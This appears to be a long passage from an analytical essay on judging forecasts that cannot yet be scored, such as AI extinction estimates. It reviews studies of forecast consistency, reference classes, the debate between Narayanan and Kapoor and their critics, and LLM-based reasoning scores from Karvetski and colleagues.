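If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, reducing it should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the answers of one model, GPT-4o mini, to reduce its contradictions. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can measure a forecaster's consistency on these now, but we won't know whether consistency still tracks accuracy over several years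 until the questions resolve.

More recent models do very well on some simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether models' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes were consistent, and whether they rated a bitcoin price above $220,000 as no more likely than one above $200,000. Most models had excellent scores on both, so these checks do little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

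But contradictions are still common when models answer related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it for the probabilities of events and their opposites. Each pair should have added up to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.22. The researchers then compared several ways of revising the model's forecasts on 1,587 questions.

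| Method | Change in Brier score | Remaining contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | 2.79% better | None |
| Using a language model with no special training to reconcile them | 3.98% worse | None |
| Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster | 6.57% better | About half |
| Training a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | 9.32% better | Less than a fifth |

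The most accurate method was not the most consistent, and averaging ten runs was more accurate than either method that removed every contradiction. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.32% to 2.67%. The reasoning apparently helped the model work out which of two conflicting forecasts to trust more. This supports using rationales as evidence of accuracy more than it supports a standard independent of accuracy, because the model learned to use the reasoning by training on questions with known outcomes.

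### Facts, reasons and models

Coherence is a property of a forecaster's probabilities, so a forecaster can be coherent without giving any argument. Ben Landau-Taylor, of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, objects to this in the title of a 2024 essay, *Probability Is Not A Substitute For Reasoning*. Citing Karger and colleagues, Landau-Taylor has also written that predictions about the arrival of artificial general intelligence are very far from meeting the conditions in which combined forecasts are useful.

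Another proposal from 2024, by a developer of forecasting software, divides a good rationale into facts, reasons and models. The developer wants forecasters to list the key facts behind a forecast and link each one to a primary source. Ideally, people with opposing views would write the reasons together, so that readers get the result of a debate without having to follow it. This is hard to achieve. In a 2019 contest for such collaborations, only four of eight pairs reached a shared conclusion.

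A model breaks an argument into steps and gives each one a number that readers can change. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that companies build AI powerful enough to cause human extinction, a 20% chance that such AI would have goals that lead to extinction, and a 25% chance that people then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of extinction. A reader who accepts the first two numbers but puts the last at 3% gets 0.36%. The two now know they disagree about whether humanity could stop a dangerous AI, which is more useful than knowing only that their final answers differ by a factor of about eight.

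A clear model can still give a very inaccurate estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that risky influenza research causes a global pandemic. Both use the same model, multiplying the chance that someone catches the virus in a laboratory by the chance that it then escapes. The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

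### Grading methods instead of answers

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards and graded the kinds of method behind them on four criteria.

- **Rigour** covers whether a method draws on a broad range of information and expertise, has a suitable way of turning them into a judgement, and can easily take in new information.
- **Uncertainty** covers whether it shows how confident the estimate is, avoids ignoring or compounding sources of doubt, and helps to overcome bias.
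- **Accessibility** covers the time and expertise it requires, and any other barriers to using it.
- **Utility** covers whether people find the results credible, and whether these help them to set priorities and manage the risk.

They graded ten kinds of method, including these six.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
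| Survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

No method did well on everything, and the most rigorous ones were hard to use. About 45% of the sources, including every one that discussed AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. Beard and colleagues suggest that forecasters keep their reasoning vague because setting it out clearly may let other people see that it is mistaken.

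The grades are informal judgements about types of method, not about particular surveys or models, and Beard and colleagues stress that people can carry out any of these methods well or badly. But a reader can apply the criteria without knowing whether humanity survives.

### Judging reasoning with hindsight

Other researchers use the outcome to judge the reasoning as well as the probability. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 120 resolved questions and only the news available at an earlier date. In some versions of the test, the agents also drew a diagram of the events they expected to matter. Separate software, which could see later news, drew a diagram of how the outcome had come about. The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events in the software's diagram that the agent had identified and dated to within a week.

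When agents could search for news and draw diagrams, they identified 10.8% of the key events in their correct forecasts and 8.0% in their incorrect ones. Their sources differed more, with 62.6% of those cited in correct forecasts also appearing in the hindsight collection, compared with 48.0% in incorrect ones. Drawing diagrams did not make the agents more accurate, as they got 64.4% of answers right with both tools and 68.8% with search alone.

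The hindsight diagrams also contain errors. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the diagrams as an approximate reference and do not claim to have captured the true causes.

Even a perfect diagram wouldn't measure how well a forecaster used the available evidence. If the volcano erupts, the diagram will contain the events that led to the eruption. The careful forecaster, who relied on a 300-year record, would score zero because the record isn't one of those events. A forecaster who correctly identified a serious danger would also get little credit if the danger was averted by luck. The method therefore risks building outcome bias into the score. It also can't be used on a question that never resolves, because nobody can draw the hindsight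 diagram.

### What survives without accuracy

A standard is independent of accuracy if a reader who does not care whether forecasts come true could still want it met. Such a reader could want a rationale to be clear, with its sources listed and its steps set out, so that other people can criticise it and build on it. The reader could also want coherent probabilities, because incoherent ones lead to bets that are certain to lose money and, as Yuan and colleagues point out, contradictory forecasts are of little help to someone making a decision. Accessibility is also independent of accuracy, but a method can be cheap and easy to use without being a good way to reason.

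Other standards depend on truth, but not on whether the forecast comes true. A reader can check today whether a rationale describes past events correctly and whether its conclusion follows from its premises. The second check also depends on truth, because people value sound inferences for leading from true premises to true conclusions. Any errors are already in the rationale, though raters may disagree about them.

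The standards that can't be defined apart from accuracy are mostly about weighing evidence. Beard and colleagues ask whether a method has a suitable way of turning information into a judgement, but it is hard to say what makes a way suitable except that it tends to give the right answer. Bias is also a departure from the truth, or from what the evidence supports. Someone who says that a rationale gives too much weight to the history of earlier technologies is claiming that it departs in this way.

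This limits how much the view can help a government that has to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Readers can reject rationales that are self-contradictory, rely on false claims or leave their main assumptions unstated. If good rationales for both figures remain, readers can find the step where the rationales differ, such as the chance that people fail to stop a dangerous AI. Choosing a number for that step requires a judgement about how to weigh the evidence, and the standards that are left do not determine that judgement.

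## The case that unscorable forecasts earn no special credence

A government that finds good rationales for both 0.38% and 3% still doesn't know which number to use. Sceptics think it should use neither, because nobody has shown that either deserves more belief than a guess. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), give the fullest version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

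Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, not to researchers making them. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download burdens people who may reasonably doubt the danger, and it owes them more justification than a number. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence.

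In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a doubter by pointing to how often similar things have happened, by deriving the probability from a theory the doubter also trusts, or by appealing to personal judgement. They argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

### Choosing a reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters call this method the outside view, the set of past cases a reference class, and the frequency within it a base rate. No single reference class is ever the correct one, but for drivers the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different datasets might change the estimate by 20%.

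Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock says that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The possible classes for human extinction caused by AI differ much more from one another.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance of human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
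| Mammal species | A typical species lasts roughly a million years | About 0.007% |
| Technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity and the internet | None has wiped out humanity | 0%, or about 4.5% with a correction for small samples |
| Other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* spread | All died out, though researchers dispute why | Close to 100% |

The correction in the second row is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival to the record. Someone who counts 20 such technologies gets 1/22. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to count a technology that had wiped out humanity.

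All three classes leave out something important. Other mammals did not build the thing that might replace them, electricity cannot pursue a goal, and Neanderthals had no chance to design *Homo sapiens*. To choose among the classes, a forecaster has to decide whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a rival species, which is much of what people disagree about.

A narrower class doesn't solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but the estimate would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

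### Looking for a theory

A good theory can provide a probability even when there are no precedents. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls with size and extend the pattern to impacts larger than any that people have seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates, so they do not require a past extinction as a precedent.

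They see no equivalent for AI, where the main unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. Even if this assumption were correct, the estimate would help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tries to model the whole risk and calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The probabilities that go into such a model still need evidence from outside it, and Bates warns that averages can mislead when those probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

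A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out another way AI risk differs from asteroid risk. Astronomers can calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, then ask how much deflection would help. AI risk has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities partly because they assume different amounts of safety work.

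### Trusting a forecaster's judgement

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability of at least 12%, while another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander has put the risk between one in five and one in three.

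Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think the people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable political principle, but a list of biases in only one direction can't show whether the estimates are too high overall.

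In many fields, readers can deal with disagreement by trusting whoever has the best track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasting skill may not carry over to unusual questions. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Yet they also say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do rather than the AI experts', because trained forecasters have done better than domain experts in past research. That reasoning depends on some forecasting skill carrying over, which is hard to reconcile with the alien example. On the XPT questions that have resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

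### How many questions separate 0.1% from 1%

Even if skill carries over, an ordinary track record contains little information about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports them exactly, and so does G, except that G never reports less than 1%.

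When the true probability p is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all questions, the gap is

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.00000033.

The luck in the scores has a variance of about 0.1. Detecting an average gap of d when luck has variance v takes roughly v/d² questions, which here is about a trillion. The logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, is more sensitive to small probabilities, but F would still need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

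These figures depend heavily on the test's design. If F and G answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally and mostly cancels out. They give identical forecasts on 99% of questions, so only the other 1% can separate them. Roughly 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart.

A test that includes only unlikely events needs far fewer questions. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% to every question, another says 1%, and one of them has the correct probability for every question. Over 630 independent questions, the first expects 0.63 events and the second expects 6.3. The forecaster who says 1% gets the better logarithmic score if three or more events happen, and the one who says 0.1% does otherwise. Whichever forecaster is right has at least a 95% chance of getting the better score.

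Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of small risks undetectable. But 630 questions is still a lot, given that the whole XPT had 172. The questions would also have to cover rare events that sometimes happen within a few years, such as coups or large industrial accidents. Someone who can tell 0.1% from 1% for coups may not be able to do so for AI extinction.

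Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to report the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The best report is the average, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure and about half the higher one. But this is also the right probability for calculating expected losses, so reporting it is not exaggeration.

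### False authority

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The remark was widely reported, including in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figure sounds scientific and so adds authority to the claim. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says most non-technical people will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such events.

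A reasoning score could make this problem worse. If a government reads that software tested on 55,463 rationales gave a top score to the argument for a 10% forecast, it may conclude that someone has checked the 10%. The score would show only how closely the rationale resembles those that went with accurate forecasts on other questions.

The test also barely detects errors in small probabilities. A forecaster who says 1% whenever the truth is 0.1% loses only 0.009², or 0.000081, per question on the Brier score. One who says 60% when the truth is 50% loses 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A reasoning score could therefore favour arguments that overstate small risks tenfold, and its correlation with accuracy would barely drop.

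Narayanan and Kapoor want published forecasts to come with a clear account of the evidence and the method, and they praise the XPT for providing one. Policymakers could then decide whether the justification is good enough for the policy. A reasoning score is a poor substitute for such an account because it gives policymakers no reasons to pass on to the public.

### Deciding without a number

Critics reply that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $40 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, and future generations don't count, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if

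0.5 × p × 8,000 > 40,

where p is the probability of extinction without it. This requires p to be above 1%. A government that believes the superforecasters' 0.38% should reject the restriction, and one that believes the experts' 3% should adopt it. A government that declines to estimate p will still do one or the other. If it uses this calculation and does nothing, it is treating p as below 1%.

But the government can know the threshold without knowing which side of it the true value is on. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argues that mathematicians should work on AI safety if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, because this would save over eight million lives in expectation. The multiplication is right, but the 0.1% is a supposition.

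Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the stakes can overwhelm the evidence. If the calculation above included 10 trillion future people, the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.0008%, and hardly anyone could rule out a risk that small. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God.

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is.

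The sceptics' standard is open to a strong objection, because it also applies to the claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. Nobody can score that forecast either, so by the same standard it deserves no special credence. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. If governments reject every estimate but require strong proof before restricting AI, they will in practice favour leaving it unrestricted.

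Hickman also argues that numbers help people find out why they disagree. In one example, you put the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and I put it at 10%. We then consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. You give such an attack a 1% chance, but it would raise your estimate to one in a thousand. I give it an 80% chance, and it would raise my estimate only to 10.2%. We now have an earlier event to watch for.

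A forecaster might put the chance of an attack at 1%, the chance that an attack causes extinction at one in a thousand, and the overall chance of extinction at one in a million. These numbers contradict each other, because the first two already make extinction at least ten times as likely as the third. Stating the numbers makes the mistake easy to find, so comparing arguments can help even when it can't establish the final probability.

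### What the sceptics would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical, so better evidence could in principle overcome it. They already accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on specific tests or effects on the economy, which resolve often enough for forecasters to build a relevant record. Hickman would use such records more broadly, giving less weight to anyone consistently surprised by AI progress.

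The milestones have to measure something important. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams. They would rather measure how AI changes the way people do their jobs.

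They have kept to this position. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, warns against "the false comfort of prediction". It also describes their plan for an early warning system to detect when AI becomes capable enough to transform a particular field. They say this system would measure the present rather than predict the future.

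Kapoor has also joined a statement with people who expect much faster change, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). They agree that AI systems will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless strong artificial general intelligence arrives first. People can check this claim within a few years, unlike a forecast of extinction.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that AI-assisted cyberattacks put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that governments may sometimes restrict a technology before it does harm, but want a stronger justification for this than for acting on harm that has already happened. They prefer to invest in resilience, such as by helping hospitals find and fix weaknesses in their software.

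When Hubinger gave the figure of 10%, they again recommended practical defences and, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), did not respond to the number directly. Many of these defences would be useful whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 10%. But a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on them, which depends partly on how likely it thinks the worst outcomes are.

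## How well reasoning scores predict accuracy where it can be checked

When a question resolves, both supporters and sceptics of reasoning scores can check whether better rationales came with more accurate forecasts. If the link is weak even on these questions, people have little reason to rely on it for forecasts about 2100. The main evidence comes from Karvetski and colleagues' June 2026 study of Explanation Quality Markers.

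### From sixty patterns to one score

The researchers took their sixty markers from forecasting practice and psychology, wrote a short description of each, and predicted whether it would be associated with better forecasts, worse forecasts or neither. For example, they expected "statistical reasoning" (using past occurrences or data, perhaps to find a base rate) to be associated with better forecasts and "simplification bias" (reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view) with worse ones.

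They then collected the first rationale each forecaster wrote on each of 368 yes-or-no questions, leaving out any under ten words. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each of the 55,463 rationales, along with the question and the forecaster's probability. The model scored every pattern 0 if absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed, and 2 if clearly present. The scoring cost about $400.

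A type of regression called LASSO turned these scores into one number. It predicts the accuracy y of each forecast i from its pattern scores x, using the weights b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|.

The regression minimizes the sum of the prediction error and a penalty on large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful patterns to exactly zero. Without the penalty, the regression could use the many patterns to fit noise in the data. A rationale's reasoning score is the accuracy that the resulting formula predicts for it. For single forecasts, the researchers used weights learned from other questions, so that a question's outcome could not affect the scores of its own rationales.

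Nineteen patterns kept a weight in the formula for single forecasts. These four had the largest.

| Pattern | Weight |
|---|---|
| The probability matches what the rationale says | +0.023 |
| The rationale calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 |
| The rationale cites only evidence for a favoured outcome | −0.010 |
| The rationale expresses extreme confidence | −0.019 |

Each weight is the predicted improvement in the Brier score, relative to other forecasters, when a pattern is one standard deviation stronger. A rationale one standard deviation above average on the first pattern and one below on the last has a predicted advantage of 0.042. That would bring the average forecast in the sample roughly level with the crowd.

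The first pattern is a basic check, which someone would fail by writing that an event is very unlikely and then giving it 60%. The second and fourth patterns sound alike, but their weights have opposite signs, which can happen when patterns overlap and one weight offsets part of another. The individual weights are therefore a poor guide to good reasoning. For instance, statistical reasoning had a weight of only 0.001, but in a separate formula for predicting forecasters' accuracy, ignoring past cases had one of the largest negative weights.

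Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted, which is better evidence that the patterns are meaningful.

### Why the study found both 0.19 and 0.51

Karvetski and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single forecast by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's. The crowd's forecast was the median of the previous eleven forecasts by different people. Comparing a forecast with the crowd's partly adjusts for the difficulty of the question, because the crowd also does badly on hard questions.

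The correlation of 0.19 is with this measure. It is so low partly because of luck. When an unlikely event happens, even a perfect judge of reasoning may have preferred the forecast that scores worse.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose reducing this luck by scoring forecasters against a combination of their peers' forecasts, weighted by past accuracy, instead of against outcomes. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted people's performance on other questions better than outcome-based scores did. But the method still requires some outcomes to set the weights.

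The figure of 0.51 comes from averages instead. Karvetski and colleagues compared people's average accuracy over a season with a score based on their average reasoning patterns, including only people who had written rationales on at least ten questions that season. The comparison covered 1,770 cases, with anyone who took part in two seasons counted twice.

A simple model shows how one reasoning score could produce both figures. Suppose skill accounts for 11% of the variation in accuracy on a single question, and luck accounts for the rest. Suppose also that the reasoning score correlates at 0.575 with skill. Its correlation with accuracy on one question is then

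0.575 × √0.11 ≈ 0.19.

Averaging over 30 questions raises skill's share of the variation to about 79%, and the correlation becomes

0.575 × √0.79 ≈ 0.51.

The score is no better at detecting skill in the second case. There is just less luck in the way.

In the real study, the measure of a forecaster's accuracy also rewarded people for updating as news arrived, and the researchers averaged the reasoning patterns as well as the outcomes. The figure of 0.51 therefore applies to readers who have ten or more rationales by the same person. For someone reading a single essay about extinction, 0.19 is more relevant. That figure probably understates how well the score tracks the quality of a single forecast, because much of the noise is in the outcome, but the study does not measure by how much.

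### What the correlations mean for a reader

Suppose a reader picks two forecasts at random and bets that the one with the higher reasoning score will be more accurate. If scores and accuracy are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, the reader wins with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For single forecasts, r is 0.19 and the reader wins about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For forecasters, r is 0.51 and the reader wins about 67% of the time. Brier scores do not really follow a bell curve, so these figures are approximate.

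The forecast with the higher reasoning score is more likely to be the more accurate one when the scores are further apart. If the correlation between scores and accuracy is 0.19, a forecast that scores two standard deviations higher than another, which is a large gap, will be more accurate about 61% of the time.

Suppose a government finds the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and the experts' 3% equally credible, and averages them to get 1.69%. It then learns that the rationale for 3% has the higher reasoning score. If the figure of 56% also holds for questions about extinction, which nobody can check, the government could, as a rough rule, put 56% of the weight on the experts' figure and 44% on the superforecasters'. Its estimate would rise to about 1.85%, which would hardly change its decision.

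### Compared with a track record

If a forecaster has a record on other questions, readers may not need a reasoning score. Karvetski and colleagues compared how well forecasters' records and reasoning scores from one season of the tournament predicted their accuracy in the next. The table gives average correlations across three pairs of seasons.

| Indicator | Accuracy of forecasters | Accuracy of single forecasts |
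|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Making smaller updates | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning score | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Older text-analysis software | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Length of rationales | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A track record was clearly the best way to identify good forecasters. By the same conversion as before, choosing the forecaster with the better track record would identify the better of two about 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for choosing by reasoning score. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.51, because in this test the scores of people who answered few questions were adjusted towards the average. Each correlation may therefore partly reflect how much people took part.

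The reasoning score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's track record did. A rationale can show that a usually careful forecaster was careless this time, which a track record can't. When the researchers replaced each rationale's score with one based on all the forecaster's rationales that season, the correlation with accuracy fell from 0.16 to 0.11. This is encouraging for people who want to judge an argument separately from its author.

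The older software in the table comes from a decade of research based mostly on counting words. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) found that wording alone could separate the best forecasters on a public website from the worst about 70% of the time. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained software to recognise when a forecaster compared a case with similar ones. The correlation between this habit and forecasters' accuracy was 0.18 in one dataset and 0.32 in another. On the full set of 55,463 rationales, a combination of older measures had a correlation with accuracy of 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters, so language models have improved the scoring considerably.

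### Better at finding weak rationales than strong ones

A correlation may not show where in its range a score is useful. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by reasoning score, and did the same for forecasters. They then measured how much accuracy rose within the bottom three groups, the middle three and the top three.

| Part of the range | Rise in accuracy, single forecasts | Rise in accuracy, forecasters |
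|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Middle third | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Top third | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The first column of figures is in Brier points and the second is in standard deviations, so figures can be compared only within a column. For single forecasts, nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the bottom third of reasoning scores. The lowest-scoring group did 0.13 worse than the crowd, while the third-lowest did only 0.04 worse. For forecasters, accuracy kept improving further up the range of scores.

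Scores for individual rationales are of limited use in choosing which forecasts to combine. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept the ten or twenty with the highest-scoring rationales. Their median was little better than the median of all thirty. The score had removed some bad forecasts, but extreme forecasts already have little influence on a median. Selecting forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season, or by a reasoning score based on all their rationales, worked better.

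Choosing between 0.38% and 3% probably means comparing rationales near the top of the quality range. The people on both sides have strong records or relevant expertise, and many have thought about the question for months. Their best rationales will cite facts, consider objections and match the probabilities given. A reasoning score could help a government discard careless arguments for either figure, but the tournament data give little reason to expect it to distinguish between the two sides' best arguments.

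### What human readers reward

Most people judge a rationale by reading it, without software. One test of their judgement comes from the tournament's last season, when forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from one to five. The raters had already answered the same questions but did not see the writer's probability. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 of these rationales, each with at least three ratings.

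They also tested human ratings and the software on newer data from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teamwork, in which 3,143 people answered 24 questions that resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants gave ranges for unknown quantities rather than probabilities of events, and later rated each other's rationales for helpfulness. The researchers slightly reworded five of the sixty patterns to fit this format, but kept the weights from the earlier tournament.

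| Rationales and judge | Correlation, single forecasts | Correlation, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Rated rationales from the tournament, software | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Rated rationales from the tournament, people | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Rationales from 2025, software | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Rationales from 2025, people | 0.19 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, people were barely better than chance at picking out accurate forecasts. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, which means choosing the better of two forecasts about 52% of the time. They were much better at identifying good forecasters, with a correlation of 0.40. The software's correlation was 0.50, but that difference is based on 141 people and could be due to chance.

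Length helps explain the poor result. A rationale's human rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of its word count, a measure that gives each extra word less weight as the rationale gets longer. But length had almost no correlation with the forecast's accuracy. Raters also liked rationales full of verifiable facts, which tended to accompany better forecasts, but they gave those facts too much weight. After accounting for the other patterns, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet raters hardly penalised it.

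Forecasters who habitually write longer rationales tend to be more accurate, so readers have some reason to prefer long rationales. The correlation between a forecaster's typical length and accuracy was 0.24. But the length of a particular rationale is not a sign that its forecast is better.

The tournament's comparison between raters and software was also somewhat unfair to the raters. GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability, and the pattern with the largest weight was whether that probability matched the rationale, which the raters couldn't check. The researchers also chose the software's weights to predict accuracy, while the raters were judging usefulness. A reader may find a rationale useful because it contains many relevant facts, yet still disagree with its forecast.

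In the 2025 data, people's ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the software's did, even though people again favoured length, which had a correlation of 0.53 with their ratings. The software's large lead in the tournament may therefore be due as much to the rating scheme used there as to human judgement. In both datasets, though, the software's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy when the comparison was between forecasters.

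The 2025 data also address a serious worry that the original correlation with accuracy was partly circular. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so they may have included the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o may then have scored a rationale more generously because the forecast came true. The training data could not have included the 2025 outcomes, yet the correlations fell only from 0.19 to 0.16 and from 0.51 to 0.46. The main weakness of this test is that its 42,809 rationales concerned only 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have shifted the results.

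### When raters disagree

A rating cannot predict accuracy well if it depends mostly on who gives it. In the tournament, two people's ratings of the same rationales had an average correlation of 0.33. When the researchers simplified the ratings to "above three" or "three or below", two raters agreed 69% of the time, only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Averaging several ratings helps because personal quirks partly cancel out. If two raters typically correlate at ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters is

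kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.33, three raters give 0.99/1.66, or about 0.60.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, measured this gain directly. They asked fifteen people to rate the reasoning in 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a scale based on the standards that American intelligence agencies adopted after their failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons. Even after two hours of training, a single rater's reliability was only 0.37. Reliability was 0.61 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the formula predicts.

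Improving the scale can also reduce the number of raters needed. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the criterion about effective use of visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly what six raters would have reached with the full scale. They argue that researchers should establish reliability before asking whether highly rated reports make accurate predictions. People in other fields have studied that question with their own quality ratings.

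Low reliability puts a ceiling on validity. If a perfectly reliable version of a rating would correlate with accuracy at R, the correlation that researchers actually observe is about

R × √reliability.

| Number of raters | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Observed validity if R is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

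Differences between individual raters explain little of why the human ratings in the tournament had a validity of only 0.07 for single forecasts. Each rationale had about eleven ratings on average, so the reliability of the average was already around 0.84. Even with unlimited raters, the correlation with accuracy would rise only to about 0.08. Averaging had mostly cancelled out the raters' individual quirks, but not the tastes they shared, such as a liking for length. A single rater's scores would have an expected correlation of about 0.04.

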